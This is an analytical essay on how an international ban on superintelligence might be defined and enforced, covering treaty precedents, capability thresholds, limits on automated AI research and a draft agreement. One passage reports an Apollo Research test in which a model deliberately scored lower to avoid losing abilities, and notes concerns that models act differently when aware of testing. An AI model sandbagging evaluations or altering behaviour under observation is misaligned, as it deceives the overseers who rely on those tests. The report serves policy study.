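In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Ball's first complaint was that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". A ban works only if every country able to build superintelligence complies, so somebody would have to stop those that don't. Ball thinks this would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power. He also argues that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe just by thinking about it, and would have to build large parts of it under guard. If the law barred everyone else from trying, one approved group would hold a monopoly on the most powerful technology in existence. Ball puts the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, and says his own nightmare is "basically tyranny".

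Krishnan called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Kaplan, too, is mainly concerned about lost benefits. He mentions AI that could design vaccines against engineered viruses. He also thinks self-driving vehicles could prevent most of the harm from road accidents, which kill over a million people a year. Tegmark says a ban on superintelligence would not affect self-driving cars, because they are controllable tools. The benefits Kaplan describes would be lost only if the ban had to be as broad as he thinks.

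The replies Mowshowitz collected answer the concern about a global enforcer better than the other concerns. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why even Ball's version of the policy would be worse than doing nothing. Another respondent pointed out that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating a central power to do it. Mowshowitz thought that Ball and Krishnan had offered only two choices, building superintelligence as soon as possible or handing the world to an unchecked authority, and he believed there were others.

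Campaigners openly discuss the burdens of restricting AI, but outside the broad statements. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that monitoring and strict enforcement are necessary, and that evading a treaty should be difficult and costly. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body that would monitor developers, enforce bans on large training runs and restrict some research. He admits that it would be hard to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity.

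But the people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence endorsed a 30-word sentence that mentions none of this. The polling has the same gap. Mowshowitz cites the Future of Life Institute's own figures, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% favored the status quo. Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but he may have counted everyone outside that 5%, including the roughly 31% who backed neither position. Neither the 64% nor the 95% measures how many people would still agree after hearing about inspectors, restricted research and penalties for countries that refuse. Supporters have not answered this objection, and they could do so only with a more detailed proposal.

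### Could someone capture or stretch a vague ban?

Ball imagined the nine justices of the US Supreme Court voting on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support such a law, but its results wouldn't worry him because he expected the justices to vote unanimously in the model's favour. He would worry about a panel that included union representatives and other interested parties, who would also ask about jobs and the economy. The many established businesses and professions that AI threatens could use such a panel to block a model that was good for nearly everyone else. Tegmark accepted that this could happen, and said he would be happy to begin with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government.

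Precise wording gives only limited protection against interest groups. Ball cites the FDA as an example of regulation gone wrong. Its trials measure average results across large groups of patients, although many diseases now seem to need treatment tailored to the individual, and he says an industry has grown up around those trials and resists change. Yet the FDA works under long and detailed statutes. A broad mandate lets interest groups gain influence even when the law is precisely worded. The Statement on Superintelligence provides a broad mandate, because "strong public buy-in" lets people withhold consent for any reason, including jobs. A drafter could limit the regulator to preventing loss of control, but might then lose the signers who joined because of jobs.

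Companies can stretch a vague term as well. Tegmark complained that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had talked about superintelligence almost as if it had something to do with the company's smart glasses. A company could use the same vagueness to define the word so narrowly that none of its own projects qualify.

### What supporters say a short text can do

Supporters mostly accept that the statement is vague but deny that this is a fault. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he signed because it was basically common sense, and that it was "not an actual detailed policy proposal". Tegmark said the vagueness was deliberate and called it "a feature".

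One argument for broad statements is that they create common knowledge, which in game theory means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A senator who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet, assuming that only eccentrics agree. Once Bannon and Susan Rice have signed the same statement, and the senator's colleagues have all heard about it, speaking up is less risky. The Future of Life Institute highlighted that pairing in its newsletter, asking who would have predicted it. Alexander defended vague statements of values on these grounds, arguing that people first learn that others care and then work out specific plans.

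The mechanism is plausible, but it can only spread what the text contains. The list of names lets everyone know that many prominent people oppose a rush to superintelligence, but not whether they would accept a particular limit or inspector, because they haven't said. The statement also shows little sign yet of influencing governments, whose two declarations of autumn 2026 don't mention superintelligence.

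Tegmark's other defence is that campaigners should state the aim and leave the drafting to experts. Reformers demanded a ban on child labour, he said, without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. Each country also already had a legislature with the authority to settle the definitions. No such body exists for a worldwide limit on AI, so somebody has to persuade governments to negotiate before the details can be left to negotiators. The campaign against landmines is a closer precedent. Six organisations launched it in 1992 with a call for a ban, and diplomats, starting with Austria's, later drafted the treaty that governments signed in 1997.

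Experts have also drafted proposals without waiting for a mandate. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out a ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power, two years before the Statement on Superintelligence. Miotti made the case again in June 2026 in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), to which Kaplan replied. Yudkowsky and Soares's website hosts If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers say they are not policymakers and offer it as an illustration. Given these drafts, critics can't fairly claim that nobody has thought the policy through, nor can supporters blame the lack of progress on a lack of text.

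The last defence of broad statements is that details would have split the coalition. Soares told Mowshowitz's readers, in effect, that he would have written a different statement but didn't want to fall out over small differences, and Mowshowitz felt the same. Ball unintentionally supported this defence when he said he would have kept silent if the text had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition about proving it safe. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept silent, but if Ball was right, adding that one condition made him an opponent. His objection surprised Kokotajlo, who assumed the condition had been added to win over people like Ball.

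Still, the size of the effect is unknown. The 2023 pause letter was more specific and still collected tens of thousands of signatures, so detail doesn't always drive people away. Disagreements that a broad statement avoids will also reappear when negotiators draft the treaty. They may be easier to resolve by then, because governments will have a stake in the talks, or they may cause the talks to fail.

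### Do vague commitments harden into rules?

Tegmark and Alexander both predict that a commitment with enough support will acquire details later. Treaties that fit this prediction are easy to find because people remember the ones that succeeded, and anyone who studied only those would conclude that vagueness is harmless. Of the four cases below, only one is a clear success. They weren't chosen at random, so they can't show how often vague commitments become specific, but they do show what conditions were present when it happened. All four were also further along than the Statement on Superintelligence, because governments had adopted a text or at least begun official talks.

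### The ozone layer, 1985–1987

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. They promised to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures" against human activities that damage the layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. They didn't agree to cut any chemical. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted controls on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, but could not agree with the European Community on what to limit. But at the same conference, governments resolved to keep working on a CFC agreement and to aim for 1987.

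Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, publicly supported international limits. American companies already faced restrictions at home and preferred a rule that also applied to their foreign competitors.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 added specific commitments to the loosely worded Vienna Convention. It covered five CFCs and three related chemicals called halons. Governments agreed to freeze CFC use at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. They restricted trade in the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out and gave developing countries ten extra years. They also let a qualified majority tighten the schedule without a new round of ratification, and within a few years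 they had changed the target from halving CFC use to ending it. Every member of the UN has since joined.

AI resembles this case in one useful way, because a handful of companies do most of what a rule would restrict. Otherwise, AI would be harder to regulate. Negotiators could specify which chemicals to restrict and measure them in tonnes, and scientists can detect violations by sampling the air, as they did in 2018 when they noticed unexpected emissions of a banned CFC. DuPont also expected to sell the substitutes. In the Future of Life Institute's launch release, Hardin suggests controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education as a similar substitute in AI. But the leading laboratories build general systems and sell them for all these purposes, so they are unlikely to see such tools as a replacement for their main product. Unlike the Vienna signers, the signers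 of the Statement on Superintelligence also have no date for the next round of talks.

### Biological weapons, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons without listing forbidden germs. Countries may not develop or keep biological agents or toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. This rule is hard to apply in some cases, since a laboratory growing anthrax for a vaccine does much the same work as one growing it for a bomb. But it has remained useful because it also covers organisms that nobody had engineered in 1972. Drafters of a ban on superintelligence, who also have to forbid something that doesn't exist yet, might well copy this approach.

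The convention's main weakness was verification, because it created no inspectors. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet Union, one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents, secretly expanded its weapons programme soon after signing, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the authorities blamed on bad meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 helped expose the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

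More exact wording would not have prevented any of this, since producing weapons-grade anthrax violates the convention however it is read. Governments later tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, and the convention still has no inspectorate. The parties did keep a loosely worded promise from 1972 to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, which led to the far more detailed Chemical Weapons Convention 21 years later. Diplomats could call that a success, but 21 years is too long for campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years.

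The comparison with AI is close and discouraging. Both activities take place indoors, have many legitimate uses, and look much the same whether or not their purpose is peaceful. A large AI data centre is harder to hide than a fermenter because of its size and electricity use. Kaplan counters that spotting a data centre doesn't show what is running inside, which might be films or online shopping.

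### Human cloning, 2005

France and Germany proposed a treaty against human reproductive cloning at the UN in 2001. Almost every government opposed the birth of cloned babies, but they disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists create cloned embryos to obtain stem cells. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban that too, while Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to keep it legal. Neither side would accept a treaty that adopted the other's position on research cloning.

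In March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments can read this as a ban on all human cloning or only on cloning that offends human dignity. Britain voted against the declaration and said it would continue to allow research cloning. More than twenty years later, no UN treaty has followed.

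Reproductive cloning hasn't become common, but the declaration probably did little to prevent that. Many countries had already banned it, and the procedure often fails or produces unhealthy animals. A cloned baby would also give a state no military or commercial advantage, whereas superintelligence might give it a huge one.

The cloning negotiations are a better guide to AI than their result. Governments agreed about the extreme case but disagreed about closely related research. Vague wording let the two sides stop negotiating but didn't bring them closer together. Ball and Mowshowitz are having much the same argument about AI. Neither wants an uncontrollable superintelligence, but they disagree about how much ordinary AI research a ban would stop.

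### Autonomous weapons, 2014–2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human intervention, since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Many participants want to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but the phrase has no agreed definition.

The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was a chance to move from discussion to drafting. Partway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2026) announced strong backing, though according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the 98 include states that were merely open to negotiating. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its 128 parties. But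 the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) tracked the text as it shrank. He clearly favours a treaty, and part of his account relies on what delegates told him in the hallways, but the changes in wording are specific enough to follow.

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
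|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", which nobody could quite explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. According to Jurist, a group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". That is partly fair, since the group's earlier task was only to formulate elements of an instrument.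 The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Lack of detail did not cause this result. The ICRC had published a working paper in August on the critical elements of a binding agreement, and a dozen states were ready to finish such an agreement within a year. The text became vaguer during the week because Russia and the United States would not otherwise have consented to it. In Vienna in 1985, by contrast, nearly all the countries that had accepted loose wording were willing to keep bargaining, and two years later their main producers had reasons to want a rule.

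Of the four cases, autonomous weapons have the most in common with frontier AI. Both involve software that inspectors would struggle to examine, a possible military advantage, and opposition from a country with many of the leading developers. The main difference favours limits on AI, because nobody yet has a superintelligent system to give up, while armies already use weapons with a good deal of autonomy.

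Løvold concludes that states serious about rules for these weapons must now look elsewhere. Opponents of landmines did so in 1996, after the same convention failed to produce a ban, and they had a treaty within two years. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A landmine ban can still save lives in the countries that accept it, but a ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies able to build it.

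## How could a rule define what is forbidden?

Governments that wanted to ban superintelligence could not just copy the word from an open letter into a law. The rule would have to apply before a superintelligent system exists, so its drafters would have no sample to test, unlike the negotiators who restricted CFCs. Courts can try a murder after it happens, but supporters of a ban fear that a finished superintelligence could escape human control, and by then it would be too late to punish its developer.

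The drafters therefore have to forbid something that happens earlier and that an inspector could recognise. They could define it by the result developers are working towards, the abilities a model shows in tests, or the kind of work that produces more capable models. Limits on training compute are a proxy for one of these, because compute is easier to measure.

### By result

The most direct clause would borrow its definition from the Statement on Superintelligence:

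> No one may develop an AI system that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

No model on sale in late 2026 meets this description, although the best AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test in which the research group gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own office. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for an employee.

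The clause's biggest gap arises because AI abilities are uneven. A system that exceeded every human at hacking, persuasion and AI research would still be lawful if it did ordinary office work badly. Today, the clause would forbid very few systems that should be allowed. Later, it might forbid a system that its developers could show was under control, unless the drafters also included the statement's conditions for lifting the ban.

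Small differences in wording change which AI systems a rule would forbid. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) requires it to be substantially smarter than humans at "all" of them. If a law used the second wording, a developer could defend itself by finding one task that people still did better.

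Researchers have tried to replace such phrases with scales. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems on breadth and performance, with a top level for those that beat every human. Stockfish had already reached that level at chess, and superintelligence would mean reaching it across a wide range of tasks. But they left the choice of tasks to others. The paper Tegmark mentioned to Ball, which Hendrycks and others published in 2025, does provide a list, dividing human intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A total score is easy to put in a law, but two systems with the same total can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

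It is also hard to decide what counts as one system. Google DeepMind's paper *From AGI to ASI* sets the bar for superintelligence at roughly what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years, according to a Chinese news report (新智元, *谷歌官宣3万字路线图*, 2026). A thousand human-level copies that multiplied tenfold every year would number 100 million after five years. If they shared what they knew and thought a hundred times faster than people, DeepMind's researchers would count them together as superintelligence, even if no single copy became cleverer. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, similarly expect general intelligence to come from groups of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. An inspector who tested a single copy would miss these combined abilities. But if the law counted all the copies together, a lawful model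 could become unlawful merely because many customers were running it.

Timing remains the hardest problem, because an inspector looking at a half-trained model can't tell whether the finished one will outperform everybody. A prosecutor would therefore have to rely on evidence of what the developer intended. That evidence is plentiful now, because several companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, but they would presumably stop saying so once building it was illegal. Scher and colleagues use their definition to state the purpose of the agreement and set the actual limits much earlier, to halt progress before anyone builds a human-level system able to automate AI research.

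### By tested ability

A capability threshold would let the law take effect at an intermediate stage:

> No developer may use or further train a model that (a) completes, without human help, at least half of the listed software tasks that take a skilled person a week, (b) breaks into the listed practice networks without human help, or (c) raises untrained people's success at the listed laboratory tasks by more than the stated amount.

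Part (a) measures autonomy, part (b) cyber ability and part (c) help with biological or chemical weapons. For part (c), examiners would compare volunteers helped by the model with volunteers who had only internet access. All three parts describe something an examiner can observe, and a model could meet any of them well before it became superintelligent.

The clause would also stop some useful models. A model that breaks into practice networks can also find weaknesses for network owners to repair. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the abilities that strengthen both attack and defence. A drafter could exempt approved defensive work, but would then have to define it. The clause would also miss any dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test.

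Its numbers would also become outdated quickly. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a benchmark, or standard test, of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. When Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. A legal limit of 50% would have seemed to leave plenty of room then. But in November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%, so that limit would now forbid a product on general sale, even though a high score doesn't show that a model can escape its developers or help to build a weapon.

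The two scores aren't strictly comparable. The exam's makers had chosen questions that leading models got wrong, which lowered the early scores, and the 2026 model was allowed to use tools. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. A developer penalized because its model scored two points over the limit would have good grounds for appeal.

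Tests of autonomy go out of date in the same way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long tasks can get before models fail at them too often, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and the length has lately doubled about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that rate, models would take a year to reach a limit set at eight times the current best. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure without new tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to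 measure. Regulators could order new tests every year, but whoever wrote the tests would in effect set the limit.

Models may also behave differently when tested. In 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave models an arithmetic test with background notes. In one version, the notes showed that a model scoring above 50% would lose some of its abilities through further training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% of the answers right in that version, and 99% when the notes gave it a reason to do well. A capability threshold creates the same incentive to underperform. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR has raised a related concern about Claude Opus 4.6, that assessments of a model's behaviour can be less reliable when the model is aware of being tested. Developers that want to stay below a threshold also have an incentive to test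 their models half-heartedly. A law would therefore have to specify how hard examiners must try to draw out a model's best performance.

One measure avoids written tests altogether. In pretraining, the first stage of training, models learn to predict each next token of a text. Pretraining loss measures how badly they do it:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next).

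Perplexity expresses the same measure in another form: e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers can track loss throughout pretraining, so they would see a model approaching a limit before training ended. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt limits based partly on loss and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

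In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea and published his own company's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He pointed out that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, so a company could keep its loss at the limit and still make its models much better at hacking. Inspectors would also need to measure every company's loss on the same text and in the same units, because models that divide text into tokens differently have different losses.

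### By activity

A rule about activity could apply before anyone had a dangerous model to test. Such a rule would mainly concern recursive self-improvement, and might begin like this:

> No developer may let AI systems do more than half of the work of developing a more capable AI system.

People disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the full version for systems that can build their own successors entirely. Yang, a researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), also thinks today's systems fall short, because people still choose which part of the code to improve and check the results. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, has called recursive self-improvement a major factor in his laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*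 (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug the next systems. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) uses it for models that keep learning after their training ends. Nobody would be breaking a law that used Anthropic's strict meaning, but every leading laboratory would probably be breaking one that used DeepMind's. Brakel, who wants immediate limits, doesn't say which meaning he intends.

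The sample clause avoids the term but needs a way to count "work". Anthropic proposed one in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Its model Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's involvement, from none to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task when it does most of it from a general instruction and people only supervise.

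By this count Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. Anthropic's current practice would be allowed if the rule barred AI from leading more than half of the work, but not if it barred AI from collaborating in more than half. The drafters would also have to decide whether a task that takes an hour counts as much as one that takes a month. A regulator could not reasonably rely on Claude to judge whether Anthropic, its maker, was complying.

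Google DeepMind counted code changes, whereas Anthropic counted research tasks of all kinds. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of DeepMind's code changes, which leaves about 12% that needed no human. Because the two laboratories counted different things, their figures don't show that DeepMind has automated half as much as Anthropic. A task that Claude leads under supervision might well belong in DeepMind's 88%, because a person steered it. AI also wrote most of DeepMind's production code, so DeepMind would look heavily automated under a limit on the share of code that AI writes, even though people contributed to most of the changes.

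Any measure based on AI's share of a company's work has a deeper flaw. A contributor to Redwood Research's blog points out that using AI changes what work a company does. A laboratory might have AI run thousands of minor experiments that it would never have paid people to do. AI's share of its work would rise sharply, although its next model might arrive no sooner. A company near the limit could also lower AI's share by hiring people for tasks it didn't need.

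### What would a speed limit count?

These problems are a reason to limit the pace of progress directly. Anthropic's safety policy already contains a threshold based on pace, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises. Anthropic reaches it when its models improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the use of AI in research plausibly explains the increase.

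In August 2026 Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. A few days later METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, and Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

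METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. An earlier analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, used Anthropic's estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its result depends on which model marks the start of the faster period. Progress became 1.86 times as fast (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) if that period begins with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast (from 15.7 to 67.4) if it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6. If a rule set the limit at two times, the choice of starting model would determine whether the limit had been exceeded.

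An inspector would also need to see the company's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting acceleration, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's investigators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

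A limit based only on the pace of progress could penalise a company for a good human idea. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help. But according to Epoch AI, progress across the industry had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, at about the time companies began building models that reason step by step. Also requiring proof of the cause, as Anthropic's policy does, would make the limit fairer but much harder to enforce.

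Regulators might instead ask how much faster AI makes each researcher. Converting this into overall progress requires a model of how research works, and Cotra sets out a simple one. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, so their growth rates add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, c, and methods were improving at rate m, then doubling overall progress means that methods must improve

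(2(c + m) − c) / m = 2 + c/m

times as fast as before. If c is between half of m and all of it, the result is 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. She also assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter about equally, so labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because the easiest discoveries come first, she thinks the figure may now be about ten.

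Others get very different answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough to double progress, and cites a forecasting model that implies about eight times. Anthropic's estimate implied about 40 times. A legal limit of ten times on staff speed-up might therefore allow progress to more than double, or might be reached long before progress doubled. The raw figures are also unreliable, because they often come from asking employees. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

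The table applies two invented limits to the published figures. A company may let AI do no more than half of the work, and progress may be no more than twice as fast as before.

| What the rule counts | Figure for 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that AI does fully autonomously | 0% at Anthropic | Allowed |
| Research tasks that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic | Allowed |
| Research tasks in which AI at least collaborates | Over 90% at Anthropic | Forbidden |
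| Code changes that need no human | About 12% at Google DeepMind | Allowed |
| Production code that AI writes | Most of it at Google DeepMind | Forbidden |
| Pace of progress compared with before | 1.1 to 2.9 times at Anthropic | Depends on the analysis |

Chan and colleagues conclude that no single measure is good enough and propose 14 to use together, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. They are also interested in whether people can keep up with what AI does, which may matter more for safety than the share of work it performs. Anthropic's figures show that this kind of oversight isn't easy to measure either. In August 2026, its monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions by AI agents, according to IT之家. The rate could be low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor missed things.

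A rule could also set a waiting period, which a regulator could check by counting days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes one in which a company would wait before using each new frontier model to improve future AI. Nobody would have to calculate a percentage, but inspectors would still need to tell capabilities research from other research.

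### Borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention

Diplomats faced a similar problem with poison gas, because many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses and chemists keep inventing new chemicals. Like the convention on biological weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a general ban based on purpose, but it also lists specific chemicals. It defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their ingredients, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and requires the types and quantities to fit those purposes. A water company may therefore store chlorine, but an army that drops it on a town is using a chemical weapon.

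The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. The strictest list includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and the loosest covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. The ban also covers chemicals that aren't on the lists. Novichok nerve agents weren't on any list when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but using them as weapons was already illegal. Governments added Novichoks to the strictest list the following year. They didn't need a new treaty, because a technical change to the lists takes effect if the convention's executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days.

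An AI agreement could copy this structure:

> 1. No party may carry out or permit work that a competent developer would expect to lead to superintelligence.
> 2. Work listed in the annex counts as such work unless the authority has approved it.

The rule's first paragraph would define what is forbidden by its result, which is vague but would cover methods that nobody has invented yet. An annex would set out the capability tests, the exact conditions for running them, and the limits on automated research. A developer who found a way around the annex would still be subject to the general ban in the first paragraph. Inspectors would mostly work from the annex, so the ban's vagueness would matter less in everyday cases.

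The convention's general ban depends on purpose, which doesn't work for superintelligence. A company that builds it to cure cancer has a peaceful purpose, but the people who want a ban think the system would be dangerous anyway. The sample clause therefore bases its ban on what a competent developer would expect the work to lead to. Experts disagree about that too, so the second paragraph requires developers to get approval before they start any listed work. Inspectors then don't have to prove where the work would lead.

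Governments would also need to revise the annex much faster. A tonne of sarin is as deadly now as it was when the convention took effect in 1997, and governments first changed the lists 22 years later. AI's best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 74.2% in 22 months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about two thirds during a 90-day objection period. Governments could let a technical body add items immediately, and each item would lapse after six months unless governments confirmed it. This would keep the annex current, but it would give the body some of the discretion that worries Ball, because the body could halt a company's work before any government had voted.

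## What would a fully drafted ban prohibit?

In November 2025, a few weeks after the Statement on Superintelligence, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a complete draft agreement in fifteen articles to show what a ban could look like in practice. They didn't expect governments to adopt it soon, and they describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise. But because the draft includes numbers, readers can work out what the ban would stop, which they can't do with the statement.

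### The general ban and the council

In Article I, each country promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so, and not to permit work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the parties will presume that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if it exceeds the agreement's training limits without permission. A prosecutor would only have to prove the size of the training run, not what the developer hoped to achieve.

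An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its initial members would be the United States and China, because they lead the field and no halt could work without them. They could admit others, but every decision would need consensus, which gives each member a veto. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the definitions and limits up to date. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

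The paper presents the consensus rule as a strength because neither Washington nor Beijing could loosen the limits alone. But either could also block a tighter limit, and the limits will have to get tighter if AI methods keep improving. Other countries could only recommend amendments, which the council would have to consider but could reject, and any amendment the council agreed on would bind them too. India, for example, would be accepting rules that Washington and Beijing could later rewrite without its consent. In return it would get access to hardware, since only members could run large clusters of AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell such chips to outsiders.

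### Limits on training

The central prohibition is on training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs of up to 10²² FLOP would need no permission. For runs between the two limits, a developer would have to hand over its training code and give officials supervised access to its data before starting. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, would each have to approve the run in writing. During training, the Technical Body could examine the model and pause the run if it found something worrying. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a laboratory in Texas would need a Chinese inspector's approval, as well as an American's, to repeat that run.

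Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the upper limit. None of the resulting models caused a catastrophe, but the paper argues for a strict limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and developers get more ability from the same compute every year. It says limiting ability directly would be better, but developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

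People could keep using existing models. Many are open-weight, and nobody could recall them because copies are so widespread. The draft does ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, which would prevent large improvements but allow small adjustments.
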